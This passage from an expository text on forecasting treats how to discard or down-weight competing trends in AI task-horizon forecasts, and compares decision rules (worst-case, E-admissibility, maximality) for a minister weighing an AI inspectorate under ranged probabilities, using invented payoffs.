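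Discarding the slow trend narrows the range, but the forecaster has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of a tenth she would keep all three trends, and with three quarters she would keep only the fast one, which gives a point forecast of 0.6. She can calculate that a threshold of a fifth would discard the slow trend about 3% of the time if the slow trend were right, and about 68% of the time if the fast trend were right.

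She should also keep a record of what she discards. Suppose one result is 0.15 times as likely under the slow trend as under the fast one, and a second is ten times as likely. Together they favour the slow trend by 1.5 to 1, so she should keep both trends. If she had permanently discarded the slow trend after the first result, she would be left with only the less favoured one. She can avoid this by reassessing both trends against all the evidence each time.

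The rule doesn't help if every trend is wrong. A measured horizon of 2,000 hours would be more than three doublings above even the fast trend. The rule would still discard the other trends and keep the fast one, because it fits least badly. The forecaster would then report exactly 0.6, just after learning that none of her trends fit. She therefore needs a separate check on how well the best trend fits.

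Allowing a range of weights is less drastic, since the range narrows and a discredited trend can regain weight. But the minimum weight of 5% is as arbitrary as a threshold. None of these methods helps much if METR can say only that the horizon is above 16 hours. All three trends give that result a probability of at least 91%, so the forecaster would have almost no reason to discard any of them.

### Comparing ranges by the decisions they permit

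A minister may care less about the width of a range than about whether it determines which option to choose. The table illustrates this with the earlier choice about an AI inspectorate. It uses the same invented payoffs and lists the options that each decision rule permits for each of five ranges.

| Range for E | Worst-case rule | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Pilot | Wait, inspectorate | All four options |
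| 0.20–0.60 | Pilot | Wait, inspectorate | Wait, inspectorate, pilot |
| 0.33–0.59 | Pilot | Wait, inspectorate | Wait, inspectorate, pilot |
| 0.20–0.45 | Wait | Wait, inspectorate | Wait, inspectorate |
| 0.45–0.60 | Inspectorate | Inspectorate | Inspectorate |

Narrowing the range from 0.20–0.60 to 0.33–0.59 changes nothing under any of the three rules. The range 0.20–0.45 is about as wide as 0.33–0.59, but it rules out the pilot. The effect of a range depends on where its ends lie relative to the probabilities at which one option overtakes another. Waiting and the inspectorate tie at 3/7. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the minister can settle on the inspectorate only if the lower end is above 3/7, and on waiting only if the upper end is below it.

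She can use this to decide what research to commission. In Lohn's terms, evidence for E raises the lower end of the range and evidence against it lowers the upper end. A study that could only narrow the range from 0.20–0.60 to 0.25–0.55 wouldn't affect this decision, so it would be hard to justify on these grounds.

The same comparison works for events that nobody will ever score. The final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group, 0.12% and 20%, can be treated as a range for existential catastrophe. The earlier safeguard is worthwhile above 5%, so the two groups disagree about it, as they did before the concerned group moved from 25% to 20%. A safeguard that costs a hundredth as much is worthwhile above 0.05%, so both groups should support it. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, because both forecasts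 "easily cross the threshold".

But settling a decision doesn't make a range more credible. The range 0.45–0.60 looks the most useful in the table, but the forecaster got it by discarding the slow trend. If that trend is right, E has a probability of 0.2, and the inspectorate is worth 20 less than the pilot. The inspectorate is worth 5 more than the pilot if the middle trend is right, and 20 more if the fast one is. The minister should see those three figures before she accepts the narrower range, so that she knows what she stands to lose if the forecaster was wrong to discard the slow trend.
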